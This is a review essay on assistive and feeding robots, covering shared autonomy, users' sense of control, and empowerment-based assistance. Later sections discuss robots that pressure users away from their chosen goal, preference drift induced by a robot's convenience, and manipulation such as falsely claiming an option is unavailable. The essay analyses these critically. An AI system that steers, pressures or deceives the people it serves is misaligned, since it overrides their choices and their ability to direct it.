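| The robot gives the right amount of help towards a goal the user rejects | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |
| The user could manage almost alone but asks the robot to do nearly everything | 2 | 9 | 0.3 |

The first two rows describe quite different experiences. One person watches the robot do something they could have done, and the other gets stuck. A designer could account for this difference by giving excess and shortfall different weights, preferably chosen by the user.

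The third row is harder to fix because the formula has no term for the user's goal. If someone has decided to stop taking the blue pill, a robot that helps them put it in Tuesday's slot with the right level of prompting still gets a perfect score. In the last row, the formula penalises what Ratzka recommends, which is handing over tasks people could do slowly so that they have time for something else. Defining "need" as the help the person wants, instead of the help they can't do without, would deal with that case.

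The robot also estimates the person's need, and its estimate can be wrong. If the need is 6 but the robot estimates 2 and offers help at level 2, it gives itself a score of 1.0 when the correct score is 0.6. Wilson and Tickle-Degnen present the model as a first step that covers one influence on dignity, and the pill-sorting robot is an illustration of the model rather than a test of it.

*Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (Wilson, 2022) describes autonomy more broadly, with four overlapping aspects: independence, choice, control over one's surroundings, and identity, which includes a person's goals and values. To protect autonomy, a robot has to recognise the person's needs, goals and preferences, adapt its help to them, communicate its intentions, and justify its actions. Wilson also observes that a robot that spelled out every correct step would leave the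 user with few choices, even if its advice were good.

Wilson's Assist software partly does this. It uses speech and gaze to place the user on a five-step scale, from working smoothly to seeking information from someone else. For example, looking back and forth between the task and the robot suggests that the user wants confirmation. The software then chooses a hint at one of four levels of directness. It treats the user's preferences as constraints when it plans the remaining steps, and it can explain a suggestion so that the user can spot faulty reasoning.

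Including goals and preferences answers the most serious objection to the formula, at least in principle. Reading a glance as a wish for help is more doubtful. Wilson cites a guide robot project in which designers with visual impairments rejected having the robot approach people who seemed to need guidance. They wanted to decide for themselves when to call it. Wilson also acknowledges that there is still no good way to measure whether such a design supports the user's autonomy.

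### Two ways of measuring it

Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) looked for such measurements in a systematic review of research on human autonomy and sense of agency with robots. They found 728 records in five databases and kept only 22 empirical studies, published between 2011 and early 2024, ten of them in 2023.

The studies in the review belong to two traditions, and none of them combined the two. One tradition comes from the psychology of motivation, especially self-determination theory, which treats autonomy as a basic need to act willingly and in line with one's own values. Its researchers measure autonomy with questionnaires. The other comes from neuroscience and studies the sense of agency, which is a person's experience of controlling their actions and, through them, events. Its researchers mainly measure how short the interval between an action and its effect seems to the person.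 The two traditions overlap mainly in perceived control, and only the autonomy questionnaires included questions about being oneself.

Results for robots that adapt their help were mixed. In a survey of people who had worked with collaborative robots, help given only as needed was associated with higher autonomy than constant help or no help. This fits the idea behind Wilson and Tickle-Degnen's formula. In an educational game about diabetes, a robot that offered choices and acknowledged children's moods increased the children's autonomy. But highly interactive support made no difference to autonomy in adult education, and a learning companion that offered choice alone had no clear effect. Glawe and colleagues suggest that it matters whether the choices are meaningful.

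The review says little about the eating arm. It left out robots that need a human operator's control or have to be attached to the body, to focus on robots that people might see as colleagues or companions. Most of the studies were also short and concerned a single task or interface. They rarely examined whether people had freely chosen to have the robot, or how living with it affected the rest of their lives. The independent living movement puts these questions first.

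Both traditions measure how people feel, and someone can feel in control without having their decision carried out. If a robot quietly leaves the salt out of a user's soup, the user may report full autonomy on every questionnaire because they don't know anything has changed.

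## Does the person lose control when the robot chooses the actions?

A diner who asks a robot arm for potatoes has set the goal, but may still feel that a machine is feeding them and that they aren't in control. This matters even when the robot does what they asked, because people may give up on a device they don't feel in control of. Most research on whether robots take control away from people measures this feeling of control, called the sense of agency.

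### How researchers measure a feeling of control

The simplest way to measure how much control people feel they have is to ask them. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) did this in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*. They had people steer a robot arm and then rate four statements, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." The statements were adapted from a virtual reality study in which two people shared control of one avatar's arm. People think before giving such a rating, so it can reflect what they know about the robot as well as how it felt to steer it.

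Intentional binding measures the feeling less directly, by how long the delay between an action and its effect seems. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when their own action caused the effect. Suppose a spoon moves 400 milliseconds after a button press. If the diner estimates the delay at 310 milliseconds when they press the button and 390 when the robot triggers the same movement, the 80-millisecond difference suggests that they felt more like the cause when they pressed it.

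The method needs a distinct action and a distinct effect, so it suits a button press better than a joystick held for half a minute. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) also points to recent doubts about whether such measures predict how people interact with a technology.

The comparator model, from research on schizophrenia, is a leading explanation of why the feeling changes. The brain predicts what an action will do and compares the prediction with what happens. If the two match, the person feels that they caused the event, and a noticeable mismatch weakens that feeling. A diner who pushes the stick left and sees the fork go straight on should therefore feel less in control than one who sees it go left. Collier and colleagues caution that the model may explain the immediate feeling of agency but not the judgement people give on a questionnaire. Both their study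 and the one by Yang and colleagues used questionnaires.

### Steering with five levels of help

Collier and colleagues had 24 people use a joystick to move a robot's gripper to a small can of tomato paste. The joystick tilted in two directions and twisted, matching the three directions the gripper had to move in, so nobody had to switch modes as people do with a two-axis joystick. The robot already had the can as its target. The usual blending formula combined the person's command with the robot's, which was to move straight to the can, and the weight $\alpha$ set the robot's share.

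The arm moved only while the person used the joystick, which also set the arm's speed until the gripper was very close to the can. So even at $\alpha = 1$, which the study calls full autonomy, the robot took over only the direction, and the person could stop the arm by letting go.

Each person rated one grasp at each of five levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, without seeing the level. Ratings on all four statements fell as the robot's share rose. Statistical tests suggest that most of the drop came in the middle of the range, with little difference between neighbouring levels at either end.

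People felt less in control just because the arm took a different route from the one they were steering. Their goals didn't conflict, since the person and the robot were always heading for the same can. But the experimenters had picked the can, so the study doesn't test whether people would have minded less if they had chosen the goal themselves.

Participants had some sense of how much the robot was helping. They performed grasps in pairs, rated the second, and said which of the two had involved more assistance. When the levels differed by 0.2 or more, more people were right than wrong, but at a difference of 0.1 most thought the two were equal. A robot could probably take over in small steps without most people noticing each one.

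Agency ratings tended to be higher when the path to the can was longer, with a correlation of 0.52 across 120 grasps. Collier and colleagues take this as a sign of a trade-off between feeling in control and efficiency. But some of that correlation comes from the experiment's design. Raising $\alpha$ straightens the path, since the robot always heads directly for the can, and also lowers the agency rating, so the two would be correlated even if nobody cared how long the path was. Collier and colleagues also treat the 120 grasps as independent when they report a p-value below one in a billion, although the grasps came from only 24 people.

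The trade-off isn't strict. Some heavily assisted grasps followed a nearly straight path and still scored above 3, the neutral point on the five-point scale.

In the second half of the study, participants set $\alpha$ themselves with a dial. They grasped a thin water bottle and a golf ball on a tee, four times each, for 192 trials in all. In 53.6% of trials the average $\alpha$ was at or near 0.5, in 20.3% it was around 1, and in 4.7% it was 0.

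The dial started at 0.5 on every trial, and in two thirds of the trials nobody moved it during the task, so settings of 0.5 don't necessarily mean that people like to share control equally. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value may have biased the result, and they suspect that the dial took too much attention to use while steering. Starting the dial at random positions would show how many people wanted 0.5 and how many just left it alone.

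The trials at the extremes are more informative, because participants had to turn the dial to get there. About 39 trials had nearly full help, the extreme that had made participants feel least in control, and only 9 had none. Participants had no obvious reason to hurry, because the experimenters had told them that time didn't matter.

### Whose instructions the robot follows

Yang and colleagues varied who was behind the robot's actions as well as whether the robot acted by itself. They showed 21 people a 90-second video of Stretch, a household robot with a single arm, and described four ways of running it:

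- The user drives it by remote control.
- It learns chores from the user's demonstrations and then does them by itself, and the user can take over with a controller.
- A professional operator drives it from elsewhere to do chores that the user has scheduled.
- It is fully autonomous, which means that it takes commands but can also start some chores without one.

Participants rated how each robot would affect their control, intentions, free will and so on, in six statements. Yang and colleagues then fitted a model to the average rating, which could range from 1 to 5:

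$$\text{rating} = 3.365 - 0.865A - 1.996T + 0.980AT$$

$A$ is 1 if the robot acts autonomously and 0 if someone drives it. $T$ is 1 if a third party, such as the manufacturer or a remote operator, programs or drives the robot. The last term, an interaction, applies only when $A$ and $T$ are both 1. For people who said they trusted the third party, the model adds another 1.250.

| Robot | Predicted rating | Drop from driving it oneself |
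|---|---|---|
| The user drives it | 3.37 | – |
| Autonomous, programmed by the user | 2.50 | 0.87 |
| A remote operator drives it | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| Autonomous, on the maker's program | 1.48 | 1.88 |

A third party's involvement lowers the rating more than twice as much as the robot's autonomy does. Once a third party is involved, the robot's autonomy hardly changes the rating. This is partly because the lowest possible rating is 1. If the two drops simply added up, the predicted rating for the fully autonomous robot would be 0.50.

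Control over the goal doesn't explain these ratings very well. The robot run by a remote operator gets the lowest rating, even though the user decides which chores it does. The robot that the user has taught also moves without the user at the controls, but it scores more than a point higher, and its user has kept a say in *how* it does the chores. Similarly, in Ratzka's account of personal assistance, users train their assistants and decide how they work, as well as choosing the tasks. People seem to think they should make the choices that fall between the goal and the individual movements, such as which mug to use or how close to come to someone's face.

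The four descriptions also differ in ways the model doesn't include. The user can take back control from a robot they taught, while the remote operator can log in whenever the robot is on. The fully autonomous robot picks some of its own chores, so it has a little goal autonomy. These differences could explain part of the effect of third-party involvement. A remote operator who answered to the user might also get a better rating than one who answered to a company. Among people who trust the operator, the predicted rating rises to 2.62, slightly above that of the user-taught robot.

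Yang and colleagues recruited all 21 participants at one American university. The participants were between 18 and 34, and 18 of them were women. They rated robots they had only read about. The survey is reasonable evidence that young people dislike the idea of a stranger driving a robot around their home, but a figure like 0.865 is not a reliable basis for designing an arm that feeds someone.

The participants also ranked the four robots for particular chores, and they wanted more control when a mistake could do more harm. For watering plants and bringing in the post, they mostly preferred a robot that acted by itself. For making a snack for a child with allergies, or fetching their own medication after surgery, they overwhelmingly preferred to drive the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last. A few ranked the robot they would drive lower because they doubted they could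 drive it well.

### Feeling in control without giving commands

A robotic arm that feeds someone has to decide when to bring the next bite. Many systems wait for the person to press a button or open their mouth, which gets tiresome over a whole meal and interrupts conversation. *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that works out the timing from what the diner is doing anyway.

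The diner wears a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone against the throat, which pick up chewing, talking and head movements. From each second of data, a small neural network predicts the time until the next bite. If that time is no more than a set threshold, the spoon moves towards the mouth; otherwise it stops. Users can raise the threshold to make the spoon approach sooner.

The robot's predictions of when the bite will happen were off by 2.83 seconds on average, only slightly better than the 3.25 seconds it would have been off by always guessing the average time. But the predictions don't have to be accurate, because the robot keeps revising them as the spoon moves. A diner who starts talking can therefore make it stop halfway.

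Padmanabha and colleagues compared using wearable sensors to time each bite with two other methods. They tested 15 people without motor impairments, strapped into a wheelchair to restrict their movement. One of the other methods waited for the diner to turn to a camera and open their mouth, and the other delivered a bite every 45 seconds. Participants felt about as much in control with the sensors as with the mouth-opening method, and more than with the timer. Thirteen of the 15 ranked the sensors first overall. The timer was a weak competitor, since nobody eating alone thought it brought the food at the right time and most found it late.

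Two people with motor impairments, a man with a spinal cord injury and a woman with multiple sclerosis, then tried the sensors at home with a different robot arm. Both rated their feeling of control 7 out of 7 when eating alone, although he had picked the least assertive setting and she the most assertive. She said that human caregivers drove her "crazy" by offering food while she was talking to somebody.

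In *Control Without Control*, Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) reanalysed comments from WAFFLE's users and from 26 users of another feeding robot, CRAFTT. CRAFTT monitors the diner's facial expressions, head movements and gaze for signs of discomfort, then adjusts how fast the food approaches and how far from the mouth it stops. Gupta and colleagues report that in 11 of 15 relevant comments on WAFFLE and 13 of 15 on CRAFTT, people described feeling in control when the robot seemed to respond to them. CRAFTT had adapted to each person, and one liked it because it was faster while another liked it because it was slower.

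The comparator model fits these reports fairly well. A diner who has finished chewing expects the next bite, so the spoon's arrival matches that expectation even though the diner hasn't given an order. Missed signals had the opposite effect. One participant said that the robot sometimes failed to notice that they were still chewing, so they had to watch it.

The counts are weaker evidence than they appear. CRAFTT's users were asked only which version of the robot they would choose and why, not about control. Gupta and colleagues inferred their views on control from remarks such as the robot "seems to understand me". One person classified the comments for each robot, and the totals leave out everyone who didn't mention control. Only two of the 43 participants across both studies had impairments.

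The phrase "control without control" also understates what WAFFLE's users could do. Chewing stopped the spoon, so they had some actual influence over it as well as the feeling of it. A timer that happened to match the diner's pace might feel just as good for a while, but it would keep going when the diner turned to talk to a friend.

However, a diner who is full and sits quietly looks ready for another bite, because talking, chewing and large head movements hold the spoon back, while sitting still lets it come. One participant complained that delaying the robot meant "coming up with something" to do, and a few preferred opening their mouths because it was a clear signal.

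The version that Padmanabha and colleagues took into people's homes also finishes its movement once the food is within five centimetres of the mouth, and from that point the diner's natural signals no longer stop it. This makes eating easier, because earlier participants had kept stopping the robot by accident when they opened their mouths in anticipation. Gupta and colleagues mention that designers can add an explicit safety override to such a system, and it seems hard to justify leaving one out of a robot that puts a fork in someone's mouth.

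### When help makes people feel more in control

More automation sometimes increases people's sense of agency. Collier and colleagues cite four experiments in which it did, though none were about robots that help disabled people. In one, people took credit for an improvement in their performance that came from computer assistance, even when they knew the computer was helping.

These results are easier to reconcile with the others if people can make the comparison in more than one way. Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could monitor agency during a task by measuring the angle between the direction the user pushes and the direction the arm moves. In their data, people tended to give lower agency ratings to grasps with larger angles. But the user's push doesn't always reflect what they meant to do.

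Suppose the diner wants a piece of potato that lies straight ahead, but a tremor pushes the joystick 20° to the left. The robot has guessed the goal correctly, so it commands a movement straight toward the potato, and its command is as strong as the diner's.

| Robot's share ($\alpha$) | Angle between the push and the fork's movement | Angle between the intended route and the fork's movement |
|---|---|---|
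| 0 | 0° | 20° |
| 0.5 | 10° | 10° |
| 1 | 20° | 0° |

When the robot does all the steering, the diner should feel least in control if control is judged by their push on the joystick, but most in control if it is judged by their intended route, because the fork finally goes where they wanted. A robot that reduced its help whenever the angle between its movement and the push grew would withdraw help from the people with the strongest tremors. The participants who steered towards the tomato paste could presumably hold a joystick steady, so the robot had fewer errors from tremor to correct for them.

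Manual control is also less useful when the system often misreads a person's commands. In the kitchen experiment in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, 30 healthy adults worked in pairs, each in charge of one simulated robot. They had to get the right food and drink to each person within ten minutes. The system used EEG to infer which of two options a person had in mind, and in tests it was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

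| Level | Runs completed, out of 15 | Runs that timed out | Average time when completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted teleoperation | 2 | 10 | 483 s |
| Shared autonomy | 12 | 1 | 425 s |
| Full automation | 10 | 0 | 151 s |

At the most manual level, people nominally had near-complete control over the robots, but they failed to get everyone's lunch on the table in 13 of 15 runs. Participants generally preferred full automation, though they wanted more feedback and a way to step in.

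The findings on agency are weak. Ratings of feeling in control differed overall across the three levels (manual, shared autonomy and full automation; p = 0.046), but no two levels differed significantly. The biggest gap was between shared autonomy and full automation, with people feeling more in control under shared autonomy (p = 0.065). Ratings of feeling helpless showed no effect. The paper's introduction states that people rated the manual level significantly worse for sense of agency, but its own comparisons don't support this.

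Full automation also failed in five runs. A run failed if time ran out or the person got the wrong item, and no run at this level timed out, so all five must have been wrong deliveries. People chose their meal and drink through the unreliable EEG signal, whereas in shared autonomy they first picked out an object with their eyes. A person who sets the goal still has little control if the robot often gets that goal wrong.

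### Compared with being fed by someone else

Nearly everyone in these experiments could have picked up the can or the spoon with their own hand. Someone who can't is more likely to compare the robot with a caregiver, and the robot may give them more control than they had with the caregiver, even though it chooses its own movements.

Older evidence points the other way. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) had ten people with spinal cord injuries use a wheelchair-mounted arm for an hour or two a week over three weeks. One group controlled it manually and the other used an autonomous mode under supervision. According to Collier and colleagues, the autonomous mode took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. People may well enjoy mastering a difficult machine, but with ten people in two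 groups, one or two enthusiasts could also explain the result.

Eight years later, in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues tested a feeding arm with ten people who had mobility impairments and showed videos of it to eight more. In every version, the user picked the food and the robot planned and carried out its own movements. In the least autonomous version, the user also chose the angle at which the fork entered the fruit, the angle at which it came to the mouth, and when it approached. Other versions automated one of these three choices, with and without deliberate mistakes.

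The study found no significant differences between the levels of autonomy, but it had too few participants to show that people had no preference. The result does suggest that automating one of the three choices was not a big improvement, and participants didn't find that it saved them effort. They said they could tolerate the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and making an error on the way to the mouth about 25% of the time.

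Participants with more severe impairments rated the robot significantly higher for control and usefulness. One man with almost no movement below the neck wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything else except its speed. Another participant owned a robot arm without automation, so he had to control every movement himself. He said that getting one piece of fruit to his mouth with it would take about 45 minutes, whereas a bite took a minute and a half in the study.

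People who can still control a robotic arm themselves may want to keep doing so and use the automation only when they need it. Participants in *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* (2024) were impressed by an arm that moved itself, but they didn't want it to do that all the time. One participant preferred manual control because it felt more independent, but would switch to automatic control when ill or less able to move.

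The best evidence from outside a laboratory comes from *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025). Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues worked with two men who had quadriplegia to design a feeding robot. The first man said he sometimes went without food because he was uncomfortable with other people feeding him. With a robot, he said, "it would be me feeding me". He died a few months before the planned trial in his home, and a friend of his took over the work.

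The user taps a piece of food on a camera image in a web app, and the software outlines the item they most likely meant. The robot then chooses how to skewer the food. The user can pause the arm at any time, send it back, or steer it directly. Five other people with motor impairments and the second co-designer each ate a meal this way on a university campus. They generally rated the robot above their caregivers for getting the next bite when they wanted it, choosing what it was, and feeling independent. They did so even though each bite took one to two and a half minutes, compared with less than thirty seconds for people without disabilities.

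Participants were comparing one meal with the robot to years of being fed, and researchers were there to move a plate or restart the software. One man who could sometimes feed himself with his own technique gave the robot a usability score equivalent to an F, though he thought it would suit people who couldn't feed themselves. But a woman who also sometimes fed herself gave it a B+, so the alternatives people have don't fully explain their ratings.

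The second co-designer then used the robot for ten meals over five days at home. In five of the meals it picked up at least 80% of the bites by itself, and in six it delivered at least 80% of them. When it failed, he took over. Reflections on his forehead and other lighting effects caused errors in the face detection, and he didn't want the robot moving a fork near his eyes by itself. Steering the fork to his mouth by hand took many separate movements, so he adjusted the arm's resting position until he could bring the fork straight to his mouth by pressing one button to turn one joint.

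Nanavati and colleagues hadn't anticipated that trick. It is hard to place on a scale from manual to automatic, because he reprogrammed part of the robot so that he could drive it himself with less effort. He told them it was "weirdly empowering" to decide to eat something and accept that it would take three times as long. He co-wrote the paper and helped build the robot, so he probably had more patience with it than most people would.

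He had also hoped to eat while he worked, but he couldn't. He typed by dictation, which he couldn't do while chewing, and he couldn't read because he had so much control over the arm that he had to watch it. He expected his caregivers to offer to feed him themselves if the robot took too long to set up, and he thought that would be reasonable.

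## Can the robot's help change the goal it is supposed to serve?

People sometimes choose partly by what is easier, and a robot can change which option that is. A user may let a caregiver feed them because the robot is slow to set up, and a diner with no firm plan may have the soup because the robot has already warmed it.

In Newman and colleagues' definition, the user's goal is settled before the robot does anything, but people often form or revise a goal while someone is already helping them. Newman and colleagues acknowledge in the same review that a robot that acts before the user asks may influence what the user does later. It then becomes unclear who is setting the goal, even though the robot is supposed to take it from the user.

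### Moving before the person has chosen

For this concession, the review cites *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making* (Newman, Biswas and colleagues, 2020). In the experiment, people sat across a table from a robot arm and three bins of unfamiliar candies. Each person chose a bin by pressing a button, and the arm handed it over. They did this three times and kept the candy, so they had a reason to pick what they liked. An eye tracker recorded where they looked, and software used this to guess their favourite.

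In the first two rounds the arm stayed still until the person pressed the button. In the third, the researchers split people into three groups of 33. For one group the arm moved early towards the bin they seemed to like most, for another it moved towards the one they seemed to like least, and for the last it stayed still.

The arm's early movement made no significant difference to which bin people chose. When the arm moved to the predicted favourite, 42% of people took that bin, compared with 33% when the arm stayed still (p = 0.612). Moving to the predicted least favourite had no significant effect either (p = 0.751). People took the bin the arm moved to more often when it was their predicted favourite than their predicted least favourite (p = 0.028), but that could happen even if the arm had no influence on their choices.

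The experiment was too small to rule out a fairly large effect. With 33 people per group, it would probably have missed a shift of 20 percentage points. The gaze predictions were also poor. They were right 44% of the time in the second round, compared with 33% for guessing, and were no better than guessing in the third-round group that saw no movement.

People's comments suggest that they may have reacted to the robot in opposite ways. One person felt that the robot "wanted" them to take the middle bin, and said this made them pick a different bin from the one they had originally wanted. Another considered switching from the candy the arm had moved to, but kept it to make the robot's job easier. If some people follow the arm and others avoid it, the robot can influence many choices without changing the totals.

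A robot has to start early to save the user much time, but the user may not have decided by then. A better predictor, which the researchers trained afterwards, was right 90% of the time about a second and a half before people pressed the button, but only 54% of the time about four seconds before. A robot that starts early is therefore guessing when it has the least evidence, and probably when its movement can most easily affect the choice.

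### A robot that tries to change the user's goal

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot designed to change people's goals. Shared autonomy usually assumes that users are right about what they want, but a user may choose a grasp that will slip, or stack something heavy on something fragile. The robot tries to lead the user to a better option and gives way if the user insists.

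The robot estimates the user's current goal and also their adaptability, $q$. This is the probability that the user switches from their own goal $g_u$ to the robot's goal $g_r$ after seeing where the robot is heading:

$$P(g_u' = g_r) = q, \qquad P(g_u' = g_u) = 1 - q$$

The robot earns 11 points for reaching the object it rates higher and 10 for reaching the other. It loses up to 0.32 points for each step on which it seems to be heading for a different object from the user. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, it would lose 0.96 points over three steps of open disagreement, slightly less than the one point it could gain, and 1.28 points over four, which is more than it could gain. The robot therefore keeps heading for the object it rates higher if it expects the user to give in quickly, and otherwise follows the user.

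In the experiment, 51 people used a joystick to make a robot arm clear two bottles from a table, three times each. They first said which bottle they wanted to take first, and the experimenters programmed the robot to prefer the other one. Of the 16 people whose robot tried to lead them to its preferred bottle, 12 switched to it at least once, and 9 did so on the last run. When the robot simply followed the user, only 2 of 17 people switched. People trusted the robot that tried to lead them significantly more than one that always ignored them, and not significantly less than the one that followed them.

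Nikolaidis and colleagues call this an improvement in team performance. But they measured performance by the robot's own points, so the improvement mostly reflects the fact that people changed bottles. An overview of the same research, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), acknowledges that a robot that always ignores its user performs best "by definition".

The robot's bottle wasn't better in any way the participants could have discovered. The robot was programmed to favor the one they hadn't picked, and three quarters of them gave up their first choice at least once. A robot in a real kitchen might detect that one bottle is likely to slip, and changing the order would then serve the user's larger goal of clearing the table. But the experiment suggests that people may follow such a robot even when there is no good reason to change the order.

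The method also favours users who can keep pushing. Someone who stops because their hand is tired looks adaptable to the robot, so people with the weakest hands might lose these disagreements most often. In simulations, even a user who never gave in sometimes ended up with the robot's choice, because the robot had almost reached that goal before it recognised that the user was stubborn.

### When people change their commands instead

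People can also keep their goal and change how they steer. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) asked 30 passers-by to pick up one of two candy-filled cups with a robot arm, while the robot's assistance pulled the arm towards places without cups. In the first four attempts, when the person and the assistance had equal control, people succeeded 35% of the time. Everyone succeeded at least once in eight attempts, some only after the researchers had made the task easier. Several people looked for a position where the arm was stable above a cup before lowering it.

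Unhelpful assistance doesn't necessarily change what people want, at least in a simple task with an obvious goal, but it can still lead the robot to infer the wrong goal. If a robotic feeding arm drifts left while the diner wants the middle potato, the diner has to push right to correct it. A robot that expects people to steer as they would without help will treat that push as evidence that the diner wants the potato on the right.

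In a second study, 24 people steered a spiked ball around a screen to pop bubbles. In one version, the software did all the steering and used the players' key presses only as evidence of which bubble they wanted. This version popped the most bubbles, but 10 of the 24 players said they pressed keys more or less at random, so the software was inferring goals from people who had largely stopped choosing. That did no harm because all the bubbles were worth the same, whereas a dining robot might serve a dish the diner never chose and record it as their choice.

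*I've Changed My Mind* (2025) presents a robot that accounts for the possibility that a person's goal will change partway through a task. For example, a guide robot leads a pedestrian to junctions where their turn will reveal their destination, and it updates its estimate if they seem to have changed destination. But the robot can't tell from the turn alone whether the pedestrian changed their mind independently or because of the route it chose.

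### How a convenient dish becomes a "favourite"

These experiments lasted minutes, but a robot at home may help with the same choice for months and learn from the results. Suppose a diner picks soup or salad every evening and slightly prefers salad. The robot prepares one in advance, which saves waiting and makes the diner 20 percentage points more likely to choose it.

| What the robot gets ready | Diner chooses soup | Diner chooses salad |
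|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 60% |
| Soup | 60% | 40% |
| Salad | 20% | 80% |

The robot prepares whichever dish the diner has chosen more often so far. If the first week is cold and the diner chooses soup more often than salad, the robot starts preparing soup. The diner then chooses soup 60% of the time, which tends to keep it the more frequent choice. At that rate, the diner has about 18 soups and 12 salads over 30 evenings.

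Suppose the robot considers two possibilities, that the diner prefers soup 60% of the time or 40% of the time. If it ignores the effect of its own help, each soup multiplies the odds for the first possibility by 1.5 and each salad divides them by 1.5. Six more soups than salads bring the odds to $1.5^{6}$, or about 11 to 1, so a robot that started with even odds becomes 92% sure that the diner prefers soup. More evenings at the same rate make it more confident in this wrong answer, and after 60 evenings it is over 99% sure.

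A robot that allowed for its influence would reach the opposite conclusion. With soup ready, someone who preferred soup would choose it 80% of the time, and this diner chose it only 60% of the time. The odds in favour of salad are

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.8}\right)^{18} \left(\frac{0.4}{0.2}\right)^{12} \approx 23$$

The same 30 dinners now favour salad by 23 to 1. To measure its effect, the robot could prepare nothing on some evenings, or choose the dish at random, and compare the results. The diner would sometimes wait longer, but that seems worthwhile for the robot to learn what they actually like.

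This correction assumes that the preference stays the same. If eating soup so often gives the diner a taste for it, the robot's mistaken estimate becomes accurate. Castelfranchi requires the robot to hold a goal only because, and only as long as, the user holds it, but this condition doesn't cover where the user's goal came from. The standard assistance game assumes that what the user values never changes, so it doesn't help here either.

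### Informing, making easier, nudging and manipulating

A robot that never influenced a choice would be of little use, so it makes more sense to ask how it influences the diner. At dinner, it could do so in at least four ways:

- It can inform them of something true and relevant, such as that the lettuce has wilted.
- It can make an option easier, for instance by having the soup hot when they arrive.
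- It can nudge them by asking "Soup tonight?" instead of "Soup or salad?", which changes neither the facts nor the effort involved.
- It can manipulate them by getting around their judgement, for example by falsely telling them that there is no salad left.

One movement can have several of these effects. When the arm moves early towards a bin of candy, it shows the person the robot's guess and shortens the wait. It also makes some people feel that the robot wants them to choose that bin.

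*Visual Proactivity* (2026) treats a robot's influence on a person's choices as useful. In one of its examples, a person is about to hand something to a robot at one place, sees the robot moving towards another, and switches to that place. This is harmless if the person doesn't care where the handover happens, but the robot's movement could also pressure someone who had a reason for their first choice.

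The robot that preferred the other bottle is harder to classify. It didn't deceive anyone, and the experimenters had warned people that it had "a mind of its own". But it resisted the user without giving a reason, which is closer to pressure than to advice. A robot that knew a bottle was slippery could tell the user and let them decide.

One check is to tell the user how the robot is influencing them. A diner would probably be happy to learn that the robot starts the soup first because it takes longer to prepare, but not that it hid the salad. The check is especially useful when someone else profits from the choice, for instance if the robot's maker also sells the soup.

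### Keeping options open instead of guessing

Another proposal is for the robot to stop guessing the goal and increase what the person can bring about. Researchers call this empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions influence future states of the world. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use this definition:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(a;\, s_T \mid s)$$

Here $a$ is a sequence of actions the person could take from state $s$, and $s_T$ is the state that follows. $I$ is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the result. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the person could choose each action sequence. If one button reliably brings soup and another brings salad, the diner's empowerment is 1 bit, and four buttons for four dishes give 2 bits. With two buttons, empowerment falls to 0.53 bits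 if the robot confuses them 10% of the time, and to 0 if it brings a dish at random whichever button is pressed.

Du and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where blocks surrounded a simulated person and an assistant could move them.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
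| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference worked best when the list of goals was short and contained the right one. When the list was longer or lacked the right goal, the assistant sometimes moved a block on top of the goal. The simulated person then waited beside it and gave no further clues, so the assistant never corrected the mistake. The assistant that maximised empowerment avoided this but took longer.

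In another test, 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with help from a software copilot. Du and colleagues added a rough substitute for empowerment to the copilot's reward, based on how widely the craft's final positions varied after random actions. This raised successful landings from 17% to 33%, mostly by keeping the craft steadier. The copilot's reward still included landing in the right place, so its designers had specified the kind of goal the player had, but not the location of the landing site.

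When empowerment had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. An eating arm with the same fault might hold the fork between two dishes indefinitely, because a bite of either would reduce the diner's options.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) measures *effective* empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does instead of the best mix of actions available, and is easier to estimate in complicated settings. In one layout of a cooking game with simulated cooks, the paper's assistant scored 91, while an assistant that inferred the cook's reward scored 39 and one that acted at random scored 69. In another layout, the paper's assistant waited until the cook put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full.

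They also prove that effective empowerment sets a minimum for the person's average reward, if it is calculated over a long enough period and certain assumptions hold. One assumption is that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. This doesn't fit mealtime assistance very well, because diners want soup in a bowl far more often than on the floor.

Neither version of empowerment stops soup from becoming the supposed favourite. Under Du and colleagues' definition, the diner has 1 bit of empowerment whichever dish the robot prepares, because both dishes remain available. The robot can therefore prepare soup every evening without lowering its score.

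In this simple case, effective empowerment is 0.97 bits for a 60–40 split between the dishes and 0.72 bits for an 80–20 split. The robot therefore scores higher if it prepares soup, which this diner likes less, than if it prepares salad. A diner who always chose soup would have an effective empowerment of 0, so the robot could raise its score by making their choices less consistent.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to a language model that helps people write code. The assistant writes the longest continuation that is predictable enough, as measured by a model, then leaves the next design decision to the person. An eating arm could do something similar by picking up the spoon and stopping between the bowls. But predictability is measured with a model of what people usually do, so this approach still involves some guessing about the user.

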